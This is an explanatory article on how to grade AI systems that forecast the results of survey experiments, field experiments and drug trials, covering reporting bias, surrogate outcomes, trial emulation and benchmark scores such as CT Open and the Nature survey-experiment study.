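Balanced accuracy, which gives both groups of trials equal weight, avoids this problem. Both systems score 65% on it, whether they are graded early or late. This assumes that the trials that report early are as easy to predict as the rest of their group. A grader who knows how often each kind of trial reports early can instead count each early positive result 1/0.8 times and each other early result 1/0.4 times, which restores the original 40 and 60. Those rates are hard to know, since nobody outside the trial can classify a result that hasn't appeared. The grader can always give a range. In this example, the plain accuracy of "always positive" will end up between 32% and 76%, depending on the 44 missing results.

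The delay is also evidence about the result. Only 18% of the unreported trials in the table are positive, so a system that knows a trial is overdue can answer "not positive" and usually be right without knowing anything about the drug. A baseline that uses only the time since completion would show how much of a system's skill comes from the delay.

*Reporting of statistically significant results at ClinicalTrials.gov* found that only half of the completed trials with posted results gave an effect estimate or a P value for the first main outcome. Of those, 60% had statistically significant results, and the share seemed much lower among the rest. A grader who uses only trials with a posted P value will therefore again include too many successes. The grader can avoid this by calculating the effect from each arm's results, where the registry gives them.

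### Does a three-month window have this problem?

CT Open grades predictions on whichever trials report during a three-month window. If trials finish at a steady rate, slow reporting doesn't change the share of positive results in that window, as it could if a fixed group of trials were scored after three months. Suppose 100 trials finish every quarter, 40 of them positive, and sponsors publish positive results after one year and the others after two. Each quarter then brings 40 positive results from trials that finished a year earlier and 60 others from trials that finished two years earlier, so the share of positive results is still 40%. Results that are never published do change the share. If half of the trials that aren't positive never report, each quarter brings 40 positive results and 30 others, and always predicting a positive result is right 57% of the time.

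The cancellation also requires old trials to stay in the pool. CT Open builds each challenge from trials likely to report during the window. If "likely" means recently completed, slow trials will drop out. At least some slow trials do get through, since a tenth of the trials in the Summer 2025 set started before 2020.

The treatment was significantly better in 64% of the superiority questions in the Winter set and 60% in the Summer set. In the endpoint questions, trials met the endpoint 83% of the time in the Winter set and 75% in the Summer set. The amount of bias can't be estimated from these figures, because nobody knows the corresponding shares for all finished trials. Some of the roughly 8,000 trials that CT Open discarded for having no results were probably still running, while others may have finished and never reported.

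CT Open's exclusion of trials with earlier results may have the opposite effect. If a company announces in May that its drug met the main endpoint and publishes the other outcomes in October, the October results can't enter a later challenge. Companies have more reason to announce good news early, so the exclusion may remove some secondary outcomes of successful trials.

CT Open could measure the bias by keeping the predictions for trials that don't report in time and scoring them when results appear. If the systems scored much lower on these late results, their original scores were probably too high.

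### Interim results and surrogate outcomes

Before the final result, evidence can come from an interim analysis of the same trial, a surrogate outcome that responds sooner, or a study of patients outside the trial.

An interim analysis uses the data from the participants measured so far. If it covers a fraction f of the final sample, the interim estimate typically differs from the final one by

s × √(1/f − 1),

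where s is the final standard error. Halfway through, the typical difference is s. In the earlier trial with 100 patients and a standard error of 10 points, the estimate after 50 patients would typically be 10 points away from the final one. This makes it a noisier answer key, but not a biased one, provided that the grader would have used it whatever it showed. The trouble is that researchers usually keep interim results confidential, and the ones that become public often do so because the trial stopped early or the company had good news. An interim analysis also misses benefits that take a long time to appear.

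A surrogate outcome is an early measurement that researchers expect to predict the outcome that matters. Doctors use blood sugar this way in diabetes, but it is an unreliable guide to heart disease. Wang and Schneeweiss, in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, list the results of seven large placebo-controlled trials of diabetes drugs that counted cardiovascular events. All seven drugs lower blood sugar. The hazard ratio was between 0.83 and 0.87 in four of the trials and between 0.98 and 1.02 in the other three. A grader who used blood sugar to judge whether these drugs prevent cardiovascular events would have been wrong about three of the seven.

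Economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed combining several early outcomes into a surrogate index, the long-term outcome predicted from the early ones using past data. Suppose past data show that people with a job 18 months after training earned $30,000 in the ninth year, and people without one earned $18,000. If a new program raises employment at 18 months from 40% to 50%, the predicted gain in ninth-year earnings is 0.1 × $12,000 = $1,200 per person.

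The $1,200 estimate equals the true long-term effect only under two main assumptions. The program must affect later earnings only through the early outcomes in the index, and the link between early and late outcomes must be the same in the past data and in the experiment. If the program places people in temporary jobs that end after two years, $1,200 is too high. If it also teaches skills that raise wages later, $1,200 is too low. Adding more early outcomes, such as wages and hours, makes the first assumption more plausible. In the economists' own test, a job-training experiment in California, employment over the first year and a half was enough to estimate the program's effect on employment over nine years. Early outcomes may not work as well for estimating the long-term effects of other programs.

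The early outcome is most useful when the system has predicted it too. If the system forecasts both employment at 18 months and earnings in year nine, the grader can score the first forecast against the observed result while waiting to score the second.

### Emulating a trial with medical records

Researchers can also imitate a trial with existing medical data. They select patients who would have qualified, compare those who started one drug with those who started another, and adjust for differences between the groups. In RCT-DUPLICATE, Wang and Schneeweiss used three US insurance databases and matched patients on more than 100 characteristics. Across 32 trials, the correlation between their results and the trial results was 0.82. It was 0.93 for the 16 trials whose design they could imitate closely and 0.53 for the rest.

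These figures are probably better than a grader should expect, because the project chose trials that suited insurance data and defined close imitation after seeing the results. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 106 pairs of trials and imitations from many research groups and found a correlation of only 0.58, or 0.83 for close imitations. Researchers did every imitation after the trial's results were published, and only 35% of the studies had a public protocol. Some researchers may therefore have adjusted their methods until the answers matched, a problem similar to leakage in backtests. The review also cites earlier work by Hemkens and colleagues, who found that observational studies published before the corresponding trials markedly overestimated the benefits of treatment.

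The seven ongoing trials that RCT-DUPLICATE predicted are a fairer test. The ratios below 1 favor the first drug in each comparison.

| Trial | Predicted ratio | Trial result (95% interval) | Prediction inside the interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAROLINA (diabetes) | 0.91 | 0.98 (0.84 to 1.14) | Yes |
| GRADE (diabetes) | 1.01 | 0.79 (0.72 to 0.88) | No |
| SEPRA (diabetes) | 1.30 | 1.16 (0.89 to 1.51) | Yes |
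| SOUL (diabetes) | 0.85 | 0.86 (0.77 to 0.96) | Yes |
| PRONOUNCE (prostate cancer) | 1.35 | 1.28 (0.59 to 2.79) | Yes |
| COBRRA-VTE (blood clots) | 0.67 | 0.44 (0.31 to 0.63) | No |
| COBRRA-AF (irregular heartbeat) | 0.69 | Still running in April 2026 | |

Four of the six predictions fell inside the trial's interval, although PRONOUNCE's interval was so wide that almost any prediction would have. On the logarithmic scale, the six predictions have a skill of about 69% relative to predicting no effect. Most of that comes from COBRRA-VTE, where the prediction had the right direction but understated the effect. Without that trial, the skill is 49%.

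Imitations of trials built from insurance records are good enough to warn a grader that an AI prediction may be badly wrong, but not to rank two systems whose predictions are close. The greater danger is that an AI system and the imitation can make the same mistake. Sampling error in a randomized trial is unrelated to what the system has read, but a system trained on medical literature has read many studies of insurance records and may share their biases. In PARADIGM-HF, a trial of a heart-failure drug, the hazard ratio was 0.80, while Wang and Schneeweiss's imitation gave 1.02. A system that had learned from similar records and predicted 1.02 would get a perfect score against the imitation, and a system that correctly predicted 0.80 would be marked wrong.

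The Duke-Margolis Institute webinar described BenchExCal, a method for reducing such errors. Researchers first imitate a finished trial and measure the gap between their result and the trial's. They then use the same data and methods to imitate a trial nobody has run, and test how the result would change if the gap were similar. In one example, they start with a trial of the blood thinner rivaroxaban after hip replacement, then imitate one in patients having knee replacements.

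The webinar's presenters say that the assumption that the two gaps are similar can't be tested. The first gap is also uncertain. In the hip trial, the hazard ratio was 0.25 and the imitation gave 0.17, a gap small enough to be due to chance. If so, dividing every later estimate by 0.17/0.25 would raise it by almost half for no reason. BenchExCal therefore uses the gap to check how sensitive the answer is, and a grader should likewise report an AI system's score both with and without the correction.

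## How AI systems have scored on survey and field experiments

Survey experiments take much less time than drug trials. Researchers show randomly chosen people a message, ask them a few questions straight afterwards, and can have a result within weeks. The treatment is usually a text, so researchers can also give all of it to a language model.

### Seventy survey experiments

In July 2026, *Nature* published *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, in which Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on 70 preregistered experiments with nationally representative samples of Americans. The experiments had 119,330 participants and measured 469 effects. The study grew out of the 2024 working paper by Hewitt and colleagues, which used a slightly different version of the same archive of experiments.

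The researchers didn't ask GPT-4 for the effects. They had it simulate the participants and worked out the effects from the simulated answers:

1. They gave the model a profile of an invented respondent. The German newspaper taz, in *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?*, lists age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and political outlook among the details.
2. They added the message from one arm of the experiment and the survey question with its answer scale.
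3. The model estimated how that person would answer.
4. They averaged the answers in each arm and subtracted one average from the other.

If simulated readers of a climate message average 62 on a 100-point scale of support for a carbon tax, and simulated readers of an unrelated text average 56, the predicted effect is 6 points.

The working paper reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and measured effects, and sampling error leaves little room for a higher one. Its archive averaged about 1,500 people and seven effects per experiment. If a typical experiment compared seven messages with one control group, each arm had about 190 people, and each estimated effect had a standard error of about 0.1 standard deviations of the outcome. If the true effects had a standard deviation of 0.2 in the same units, even perfect predictions of them would have had an expected correlation of only 0.89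 with the measured effects.

Leakage is an unlikely explanation for the result. In the working paper, the correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies that could not have been in GPT-4's training data, and a model that relied on remembered results should have done much worse on them. The 0.90 doesn't show that GPT-4 predicts new studies better than old ones, since a correlation also rises when the effects vary more. In the Nature version, the correlation also stayed high for studies that nobody had published or posted by the model's cutoff, and for predictions from open-weight models. The open-weight results make the finding easier to check because anyone can download and rerun the models. Companies can change or retire their own models without notice, as the economist Steve Bickley points out in a commentary on the study.

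### Effects twice too large

GPT-4's predicted effects were around twice as big as the real ones, according to Bickley. As the inflated system in an earlier example showed, a correlation doesn't reveal this. The damage to squared error is larger than it may seem. Write p for the predicted effect and t for the measured one. Then

E(p − t)² = E(p²) − 2E(pt) + E(t²)

The mean squared error of predictions p against trial results t is E(p²) − 2E(pt) + E(t²). If halving the predictions gives the best fit, then E(pt) is half of E(p²), and the first two terms cancel. The remaining E(t²) is the error from predicting no effect for every treatment. Predictions that need halving therefore have zero skill, however well they correlate with the results. After halving, their skill is the square of the correlation (measured around zero), which is 72% for a correlation of 0.85.

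The figure of two might instead be the ratio of the typical size of the predictions to the typical size of the effects. In that case, the uncorrected predictions would have a skill of −60%, considerably worse than predicting no effect.

Overestimated effect sizes matter for pilot testing, one of the uses that Ashokkumar and colleagues assessed. A researcher who plans an experiment around a predicted effect twice the true size will recruit only a quarter of the participants needed.

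The right factor for correcting predictions depends on the model, although halving them all is easier. *LLMs in the Lab*, a small study of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, simulated a math reasoning task and a social judgment task. All three models got the direction of the effects right, but Gemini consistently overestimated their size, while Perplexity came closest to the human data. So a grader should estimate the factor for each model from earlier experiments and then test it on new ones.

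### Human forecasts as the yardstick

Human forecasts of experiments are a more demanding baseline for AI than a prediction of "no effect". In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope asked 208 academics to forecast how 15 treatments, such as different payments, would change people's effort on a simple online task. The average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Forecasters with higher academic rank or more citations were no more accurate than the others, and experts were no better than non-experts at ranking the treatments. DellaVigna and Eva Vivalt later set up the Social Science Prediction Platform, where researchers collect forecasts of a study before they know its results.

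Averaging helps so much because it shrinks the errors that forecasters don't share. If each person's forecast misses by a shared 1 point plus a personal error with a standard deviation of 4 points, one forecaster's expected squared error is 1 + 16 = 17. For the average of 100 forecasters, it is 1 + 0.16, or about 1.2. GPT-4's accuracy in the Nature study was similar to that of pooled human forecasts, so it was probably more accurate than most of the individuals in the pool. GPT-4 would gain less from averaging many simulated respondents, because they all share one model's errors.

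taz reports that human forecasters also overestimated the effects. Bickley notes that combining GPT-4's predictions with human ones was more accurate than either alone. If two sources have errors of the same size with a correlation of 0.5, averaging them reduces the squared error by a quarter. But averaging can't remove an exaggeration that both sources share, so the combined forecast may still need shrinking.

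In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and 119 human experts to forecast the results of one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation between the pooled forecasts and the measured effects was 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87 for the experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5. The gap between GPT-4 and the experts is too small to show that either forecasts better, especially since all the effects come from a single experiment. In a second study, volunteers from a university's pool made significantly more accurate forecasts when they could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4.

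Human forecasts can be a poor benchmark. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts of a randomized trial that tested whether AI chatbots help people carry out laboratory tasks. The median forecast was that 12% of participants with only the internet and 27% of those with AI would succeed at three core tasks. The actual figures were 7% and 5%, so a prediction of no effect would have been far closer than the median forecast. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, did better than specialists in biosecurity or virology. An AI system that matched the specialists on this trial would have been badly wrong, so a grader needs to compare AI predictions with a "no effect" baseline as well as with human forecasts.

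### Why scores fell on the megastudies

Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 15 megastudies with 606 effects. A megastudy is one large experiment that tests many treatments at once on the same outcome. For example, it might test 20 text messages that remind people to get a flu shot. GPT-4's predictions correlated less strongly with the measured effects than they did for the survey experiments, but about as strongly as pooled expert forecasts did.

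Part of the drop may be statistical. Treatments with the same goal tend to have similar effects, so sampling error accounts for a larger share of the variation in the results. If the true effects in a megastudy have a standard deviation half as large as the standard error, the reliability R is 0.2, and a system that predicted every true effect exactly would have an expected correlation of only 0.45 with the measured effects. The same limit applies to the experts' forecasts, which may be one reason their correlations were comparable to GPT-4's.

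A correlation across many separate experiments can also give too much credit. Here are a system's predictions for two experiments with three messages each.

| | Experiment on a topic where opinions are fixed | Experiment on a topic where opinions are easy to change |
|---|---|---|
| Measured effects | 1, 2, 3 | 11, 12, 13 |
| Predicted effects | 3, 2, 1 | 13, 12, 11 |
| Correlation within the experiment | −1 | −1 |

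The correlation across all six messages is 0.95. The system correctly predicts which topic is easier to persuade people on, but it ranks the messages within each topic backwards, so a campaign that relied on its predictions would choose the worst message on each topic. A megastudy is like one column of this table, so it is the better test for anyone choosing among similar treatments. Graders should report the correlation within each experiment as well as the overall one.

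Survey and field experiments also measure different outcomes. A survey experiment usually records people's opinions a minute after they receive the message. According to taz, the megastudies included field experiments, which measure what people do in ordinary life. To predict whether a reminder gets someone to a clinic three weeks later, a system has to account for people who forget or can't take the morning off.

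Accurate rankings can also be used to cause harm. Bickley describes a test of whether GPT-4 could identify the social media posts most likely to reduce people's willingness to get a COVID vaccine. A model that refuses to write such posts may still pick the most effective ones from an existing set, even if it overestimates their effects.

### 276 field experiments in economics

Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, tested only predictions of an effect's direction. They started with 6,544 papers published in leading economics journals between 2000 and 2024 that mentioned field experiments, and narrowed them to 276 papers with 1,261 usable conclusions. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus extracted each experiment's design and conclusions. It then wrote two false versions of each conclusion, one with the direction reversed and one stating that there was no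 relationship.

For each question, an OpenAI model read a study's design and tried to pick the original conclusion from three statements shown in random order. The other two statements were false versions of that conclusion. In one case, the original conclusion was that receiving housing vouchers reduces quarterly employment rates, and the false versions were that vouchers increase employment and that they have no relationship with it. The researchers repeated each question 20 times and used the share of correct choices as the score.

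| Model | Chooses at once | First lists the factors that should decide the choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61% | 68% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 66% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 78% |

Random guessing would score 33%, which is too low a baseline because papers in leading journals mostly report effects. A guesser who never chose "no relationship" would be right nearly half the time, and one who always chose the direction the researchers hoped for might do much better. It would help to test GPT-4o on the three statements alone, without the study design. If it still scored 70%, most of its 78% would come from knowing which findings sound publishable.

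The 78% also does not measure accuracy on effect sizes. The researchers removed the numbers from the 86 conclusions that gave them, so "job training increases income by 30%" would become "job training increases income". They did this because earlier work had found effect sizes hard to predict.

To test for leakage, Chen and colleagues compared GPT-4o's accuracy on papers from different years. The model's training data ended in October 2023, but it was most accurate on papers from 2024, which they take as evidence against memorization. However, economists usually circulate working papers long before journal publication, so many of the 2024 results were probably online before the cutoff. Zhang and Stadie also showed that before-and-after comparisons like this one can't separate leakage from other differences between old and new questions. A better test would date each result by its first public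 draft.

### Which results the models miss

In this study, GPT-4o was right in nearly all 20 attempts for 71% of the conclusions and wrong in nearly all 20 for 18%. Its results were therefore consistent for 89% of the conclusions, but about one in five of those consistent results was wrong. Getting the same answer several times gives a user little reason to trust it more.

Chen and colleagues attribute the failures to complex social issues such as ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, but the evidence for this is weak. They had Claude label 955 of the conclusions by topic and by positive or negative tone, and tested whether these labels predicted accuracy. No topic significantly predicted accuracy by itself. Some combinations of topic and tone did, but all the labels together explained between 2% and 8% of the variation in accuracy across the six versions of the analysis. For GPT-4o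 in its best setting, the labels as a whole were not significantly related to accuracy. Some of the individual findings are probably due to chance, since each version tested 14 coefficients.

AI systems are more likely to have difficulty with surprising results. A language model learns from what people have written, so it will tend to expect what people expect, and both GPT-4 and human forecasters overestimated effects in the Nature study. Most experiments confirm what a well-read person would have guessed, and a system can score well on those without knowing anything that the researchers didn't. The useful predictions are those that go against the consensus and turn out right. A grader can look for them by scoring a system separately on the experiments where the pooled human forecast was badly wrong. Leakage also helps most on these questions, so this test needs unpublished results or locked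 predictions. The grader must also give every system the same questions, and shouldn't read much into a system beating the human pool, because questions chosen for the humans' mistakes guarantee that the humans score badly.

Even a model that predicts people's behavior well can get a policy question wrong if the description leaves out details such as who runs the program. The result can depend on that, as it did with the contract teachers in Kenya. This is a particular problem for trials in developing countries, where the organization running a program often changes. Accuracy across economics journals as a whole doesn't show how well a system handles this problem.

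### Effects that appear only in the simulation

Few of Chen's questions are likely to have "no relationship" as the right answer. Cui, Li and Zhou tested what happens when people show no effect, by having language models act as the participants in 156 randomly selected experiments from psychology and management. An earlier version of their study, covering 154 experiments, supplied the results on interactions reported above. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) report in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that the models in the study reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. The correlation between simulated and human effect sizes was about 0.5, and the simulated effects were again too large.

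Suppose 60 of 100 effects were significant in the human experiments. A model with both rates would produce significant results for about 49 of those 60 effects and 33 of the other 40. Of its 82 significant results, 60% would match a significant human result, the same share as among all 100 effects, so a significant result from such a simulation would be no evidence that people would show one. The real models may not be this bad, because the two highest figures may come from different models.

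Small differences easily reach statistical significance in simulations because researchers can simulate as many respondents as they like, and because simulated respondents may give more uniform answers than people do. With 200 people per arm and answers that have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the difference between two arms has a standard error of 0.12. If the same number of simulated respondents give answers with a standard deviation of only 0.3, the standard error is 0.03. A difference of 0.1 points would then be significant in the simulation but not in the human experiment.

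Some of the 83% may be real effects that the human experiments were too small to detect. A grader can check this by comparing the size of the simulated effect with the human estimate and its standard error. For example, a human estimate of 0.05 points with a standard error of 0.12 is consistent with a simulated effect of 0.1 but rules out one of 0.8.

### Why a simulated treatment can be confounded

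Gui and Toubia argue in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* that a simulation can lose the benefits of random assignment even when the researcher changes only one detail in the prompt.

If a simulated experiment offers shoppers a soda for $2 in one arm and $4 in the other without describing the shop, the model has to fill in the setting, and a $4 soda suggests an airport. In a real supermarket experiment, 50% of shoppers might buy at $2 and 20% at $4, an effect of −30 percentage points. If the model assumes a supermarket at $2 but an airport at $4, where 45% would buy, the simulated effect is −5 points. This mixes the effect of the price with the effect of the change in shop. Simulating more shoppers doesn't help, because the $4 arm would still be set in an airport.

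Gui and Toubia compared simulated shoppers with a real pricing experiment and got implausible results when the simulated shoppers knew nothing of the design. Adding details such as the shop, the shopper's income and the prices of other drinks distorts the answer in a different way, because the simulated shopper responds to details that a real one would ignore. They find it more promising to tell the model about the experiment, for instance that the researchers set the price at random. They argue that better training data can't fully fix the problem, because it comes from an ambiguous prompt. This limit would also apply to fine-tuning on past experiments, which Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) explore in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*.

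Many survey experiments are less exposed to this problem because their real participants also see only a text, and whatever they infer from it is part of the treatment's effect. If a message quoting a worried doctor makes readers think that a disease is spreading, it should do the same to a simulated reader. The problem arises when the text stands in for something that people would see for themselves, such as a shop, a classroom or a job. This difference may be another reason GPT-4 did so well on the 70 survey experiments.

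A researcher can also ask the model to forecast the effect without a simulation, as Chen and colleagues did for the effect's direction. One prompt then describes both arms, so the model is less likely to assume a different shop for each. Comparing the two methods on the same experiments would show how much of a system's error comes from the simulation.

### Newer models and digital twins

The models in these studies are old. Ashokkumar and colleagues relied mainly on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and the newest model Chen and colleagues tested was GPT-4o. Newer models might do better, but probably not by much on the correlation for survey experiments, which is already close to the maximum that sampling error allows. There is far more room for improvement on effect sizes and megastudies.

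Tests of more recent models often don't measure how well they predict treatment effects. Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2026) gives results for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6, which answered as "digital twins" of the Americans in a January 2026 survey that involved no treatment. The sets of questions on which the two models came within an average of 5 percentage points of the real answers only partly overlapped, so a user can't assume that one model will succeed where another did.

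Other digital twins have scored well. Hullman and colleagues describe one study that built simulations of 1,000 people from long interviews. The simulations predicted each person's answers to the General Social Survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Simulations in another study scored 88% on a similar measure for behavioral economics experiments.

A twin can get a high score of this kind without predicting treatment effects at all. Suppose a message moves 5% of people from "no" to "yes", and a twin always repeats each person's usual answer. It will be right about everyone in the control group and 95% of the people who saw the message, but it will predict an effect of zero. To grade a twin's causal predictions, a researcher has to compare its answers between the arms of an experiment, as with any other simulated respondent. *Digital Twins are Funhouse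 Mirrors* (2025) compares twins with humans in a series of preregistered studies, including one on nudges against misinformation, and reports five systematic distortions.

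## How AI systems have scored on drug trials

Drug trials are a harder test for language models than survey experiments, because a researcher can give a model every word of a survey message, but no written description contains everything a drug does in the body. Drug trials are hard for people to predict too. According to a Reuters story that KSL carried in October 2026, only about 12% of the drug candidates that companies test in people win approval, a share that has changed little in decades.

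Researchers tried to predict trial results before today's language models existed. In 2019, Lo, Siah and Wong used conventional machine learning to predict which drugs regulators would approve, and in 2022 Fu, Huang and colleagues published HINT, a neural network that predicts trial outcomes. *DeepImagine* (2026) explains that the test sets from that period are a poor way to grade language models because experts never validated them and many of the results are probably in the models' training text. Wang and colleagues ran HINT and a version of the 2019 method on CT Open's questions, so the old and new approaches can be compared on the same trials.

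### CT Open's results

CT Open's Winter 2025 set has 605 questions and its Summer 2025 set has 857. For each question, Wang and colleagues gave the language models the trial's title, description and eligibility criteria, the outcome, the arms, and a description of the drug if they had one. They ran each model three times and averaged the scores. They trained the conventional models on older trials, 91% of which had started before 2020.

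Here are the balanced accuracies (%) on the Summer set, the one less likely to contain leaked results.

| System | Superiority (662 questions) | Endpoint (146) | Comparative effect (49) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer every time | 50 | 50 | 33 |
| HINT (2022) | 63.9 | 66.9 | 45.7 |
| Version of the 2019 method | 62.9 | 63.3 | 46.7 |
| Random forest | 61.6 | 66.5 | 45.7 |
| XGBoost | 69.8 | 63.3 | 44.6 |
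| Small neural network | 67.6 | 67.8 | 85.9 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1 | 67.2 | 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.4 | 53.6 | 44.7 |
| o3-mini | 71.9 | 59.5 | 59.8 |
| GPT-5 | 73.7 | 58.2 | 64.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.7 | 57.9 | 49.6 |
| o3-mini with a search agent | 74.0 | 62.8 | 92.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with similar trials | 74.1 | 62.7 | 50.0 |

On superiority questions, which ask whether the treatment was significantly better than the comparator, the best systems score about 74%. That is far better than guessing, but a perfect score isn't possible. In the earlier example, where half the drugs did nothing and the rest had trials with 80% power, even a forecaster who knew every true effect would have reached a balanced accuracy of about 88%.

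The 662 questions in this set can't show which of the top systems is best. If they were independent, a score of 73% would have a standard error of about 1.8 points. But they come from at most 240 trials, and outcomes in the same trial tend to succeed or fail together, so the real figure may be closer to 3. Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, scored within a point of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. Wang and colleagues report that result only in the appendix. Their main results include only random forest and the small neural network as conventional baselines, so GPT-5 seems to lead conventional methods by 6 points.

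The language models had one advantage in that their superiority scores were steadier. In the Winter set, GPT-5 scored 71.2% and the best conventional method, random forest, scored 63.8%. Logistic regression scored 58.6% there but more than 14 points higher in the Summer set, with the same training data. A user who picked the best conventional method from the Winter results would have chosen random forest, which came sixth of seven in the Summer set.

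On the Summer endpoint questions, every conventional method in the table beat every language model, including those with extra tools. HINT, by then three years old, scored almost 9 points higher than GPT-5. But only 37 of the 146 questions had a negative answer, so each score has a standard error of at least 4 points. GPT-5 also beat all the conventional methods on the Winter set.

The 92.8% score for o3-mini with a search agent is the most striking in the table, but also the least reliable. Only three of the 49 comparative-effect questions had an answer other than "no significant difference". A score of 92.8% corresponds to getting those three and 36 of the other 46 right, for a total of 39 correct answers, while always answering "no significant difference" would get 46 right.

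### What the conventional models use

Wang and colleagues examined how random forest and logistic regression made their predictions. They shuffled one kind of information at a time between trials and recorded how much worse the predictions became. Shuffling the details of the outcome, the comparator, the patients' condition or the eligibility criteria worsened the predictions most. Among the non-text information, the trial's locations and the type of sponsor mattered most.

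A model could score well using this information, even with very little data on the drug. If trials against placebo succeed more often than trials against an active drug, the model can learn that pattern and apply it to any new treatment. Its forecasts would be useful to an investor, but they wouldn't be causal predictions about the treatment. A grader could separate the two skills by asking about pairs of trials with similar designs but different drugs.

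Wang and colleagues did not give the language models numbers and categories such as the trial's phase and enrollment, because including them made the models' predictions worse. Enrollment largely determines a trial's power, and every CT Open question is about statistical significance, so enrollment should be useful to a good forecaster. Wang and colleagues suggest that a language model might do better by training a conventional model itself than by answering directly.

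A survey of the wider field, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), also finds mixed evidence for forecasting systems built on language models. In some of these systems, removing the language model leaves accuracy unchanged or improves it. The survey therefore recommends testing each component separately and comparing the whole system with strong baselines that don't use a language model. Compared with such baselines, the language models in CT Open matched the best conventional method on one kind of question and trailed it on another.

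### Similar trials and search agents

Wang and colleagues also gave the models the results of similar completed trials. On superiority questions, this raised the scores of o3-mini, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 in both sets, by about 1 point at most. On endpoint questions, the change ranged from a loss of 2.7 points for GPT-5 to a gain of 4.9 for Opus 4.5, both in the Summer set.

Small models gained more from seeing similar trials, probably because the larger models already know much of this history. Without help, Qwen2.5-14B and DeepSeek-R1-14B were close to guessing on endpoint questions. Showing them similar trials raised their scores by 13 and 10 points in the Winter set and by 5 and 6 in the Summer set. In early tests, however, adding animal and observational studies consistently made the predictions worse, so Wang and colleagues stopped supplying them.

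CT Open tested search agents, which are language models that can look for their own evidence. An agent could run searches and open web pages from before the cutoff date for up to 25 rounds. This raised o3-mini's superiority score by 2 points in the Summer set and barely changed it in the Winter set. On endpoint questions, it raised the score by 3.4 points in one set and lowered it by 3.6 in the other. With Qwen2.5-14B, the agent scored 23.7% on comparative-effect questions in the Summer set, well below the 33% from always giving the same answer.

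The agent made some surprising finds. It came across a website for patients, searched it more deeply and found a blog by someone who had taken part in a similar trial, which Wang and colleagues judged useful evidence. One patient's account can't establish a drug's average effect, but it may describe side effects or a treatment schedule that would make many people drop out.

Running the search agent with o3-mini cost more than $1,000, so Wang and colleagues didn't try it with GPT-5 or Opus 4.5. That is a lot for an academic test but very little for a company deciding whether to start a large trial. The results don't show whether a search agent would help the stronger models.

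All these scores are for models that OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced. Newer models can enter CT Open's live challenges, and Wang and colleagues scheduled the first two leaderboards for September and December 2026. The winner of a leaderboard will usually be lucky as well as good. If 50 equally skilled systems entered and each score had an independent standard error of 3 points, the winner would score almost 7 points above its true skill on average. Giving every system the same questions reduces this effect, since a hard set lowers everyone's score, but doesn't remove it, so a winner should have to repeat its success in the next challenge.

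### A forecast for VESALIUS-CV

VESALIUS-CV tested evolocumab, an injection that lowers LDL cholesterol by blocking a protein called PCSK9, in about 12,000 people who had atherosclerosis or diabetes but had never had a heart attack or stroke. According to Yesil Science's *AI accurately predicted a major heart drug trial* (2026), which summarizes a preprint by Perlman, Goldstein and colleagues, an AI model predicted a hazard ratio of 0.78 (95% interval 0.70 to 0.87). The trial found 0.75 (0.65 to 0.86).

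Perlman and colleagues trained the model, which isn't a chatbot, on individual patient records and a database of drug facts, then used it to simulate both arms of the trial. Their approach therefore resembles the trial emulations in RCT-DUPLICATE.

Errors in hazard ratios are roughly symmetric on the logarithmic scale, so the forecast is graded on that scale. The trial's standard error is (ln 0.86 − ln 0.65) / 3.92 ≈ 0.071, and the forecast missed by ln 0.78 − ln 0.75 ≈ 0.039, or about 0.55 standard errors. Even a perfect forecast of the true effect would typically miss by about one standard error, so this forecast did as well as could be expected.

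The result was also not very hard to predict. The FOURIER trial had shown in 2017 that evolocumab prevents cardiovascular events in people with established cardiovascular disease (Patient Care Online, 2025). A forecaster who knew the drug worked in these sicker patients could have guessed that it would also prevent about a fifth of events in people without a previous heart attack or stroke. *The Effect of EVolocumab in PatiEntS at High CArdiovascuLar RIsk* (Bohula, 2025), the presentation of the later trial's results, does describe the benefit for this group as unknown beforehand.

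| Forecast | Miss in standard errors | Skill compared with "no effect" |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard ratio 0.78 (the AI model) | 0.55 | 98% |
| Hazard ratio 0.80 (a fifth fewer events) | 0.90 | 95% |
| Hazard ratio 1.00 (no effect) | 4.0 | 0% |

Even if the true ratio were 0.78, a forecast of 0.80 would score better in about 43% of trials of this size, and it would take about 127 such trials to show that 0.78 was the better forecast. If the true ratio were 0.75, about eight trials would be enough. One trial isn't enough to tell whether the simulation added anything to the guess. Evolocumab was also already on the market, and Orr Inbar, who runs the trial-simulation company QuantHealth, calls predicting a patient's response to such a drug "the easy version" of the problem (Buntz 2026, *The startup QuantHealth claims it can predict how any patient will respond*).

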